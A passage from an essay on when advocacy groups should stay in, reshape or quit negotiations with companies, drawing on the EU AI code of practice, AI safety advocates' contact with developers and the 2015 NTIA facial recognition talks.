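Those who stay argue that leaving lets the companies write the text alone. The European AI code of practice offers mixed evidence. Reporters Without Borders left the talks in April 2025, citing the industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. After the final code came out that July, the human rights group WITNESS wrote in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it saw some progress but that the real test lay ahead. A coalition of European creators called the months of negotiation a failure, according to the European Federation of Journalists, a member.

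Some safety advocates refuse to talk to developers for a different reason. They think the companies are racing to build something nobody can control, and that meetings with respected critics make the race look responsible. They also think that people who privately want all development to stop, but keep their access by asking for better tests, mislead the public about what they believe.

People who stay in contact can reply that insiders have information and influence that outsiders lack. The METR and Redwood researchers could examine the July break-in because OpenAI let them see its records. Zvi would have gone further than the employees' letter on pacing AI, but he took it as strong evidence that support for preventing catastrophe was greater than he had expected. Neither example shows that contact slows the race. A participant can at least answer the charge of dishonesty by publishing their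 full view before accepting an invitation. If the company then withdraws the invitation, the participant learns something about what the company wanted.

### When to continue, change the format or leave

Before joining, a participant should write down which of the five results they want, how they will measure it, when they will decide whether to stay, and what they would do instead. They should continue if, by that date, the result has improved more than it probably would have without the talks. If it hasn't, and the cause seems to be the choice of people, subject or audience, they should try another format. They should leave if the other side refuses the smallest commitment that would make the talks worthwhile and no change of format seems likely to help. They should also leave if they could now achieve more elsewhere.

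The American talks on facial recognition, an early commercial use of AI, are a good test case for these rules. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wanted companies and privacy advocates to write a voluntary code. It organised a dozen meetings over 16 months (Mintz, 2015). In June 2015 all nine advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. They said in a joint statement that people should at least be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies identifying them by name (EFF, 2015). They could not get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise" (Common Dreams, 2015).

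The NTIA said the process had made good progress, according to Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) reports that an industry group thought consensus was still possible on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing. Those were substantive subjects for a code, but they did not include the commitment that mattered most to the advocates.

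There was also little sign that the talks had changed what companies did. Alvaro Bedoya, a privacy scholar who took part, said that most leading companies already turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, he attributed this to state laws and good business sense. He added that trade associations were taking a less protective position than the companies they represented. That suggests changing the format so that advocates negotiate with the companies directly. But Grant (2015), speaking for the Consumer Federation of America in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, argued that companies had no incentive to accept limits on their business. If she was right, negotiating with them directly would not have helped without the threat of a law.

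The advocates also had a good alternative. Illinois had required companies to get consent before collecting people's face data since 2008, and Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law. The NTIA process continued without the advocates and in June 2016 produced recommendations that several of those who had left said did not deserve the name "best practices", according to U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016). Leaving did not prevent a weak text, but it kept the companies from claiming that consumer groups had approved it. By the rules above, the advocates were right to leave and probably stayed too long. They could have asked about the public street at the first meeting and set a date for an answer.
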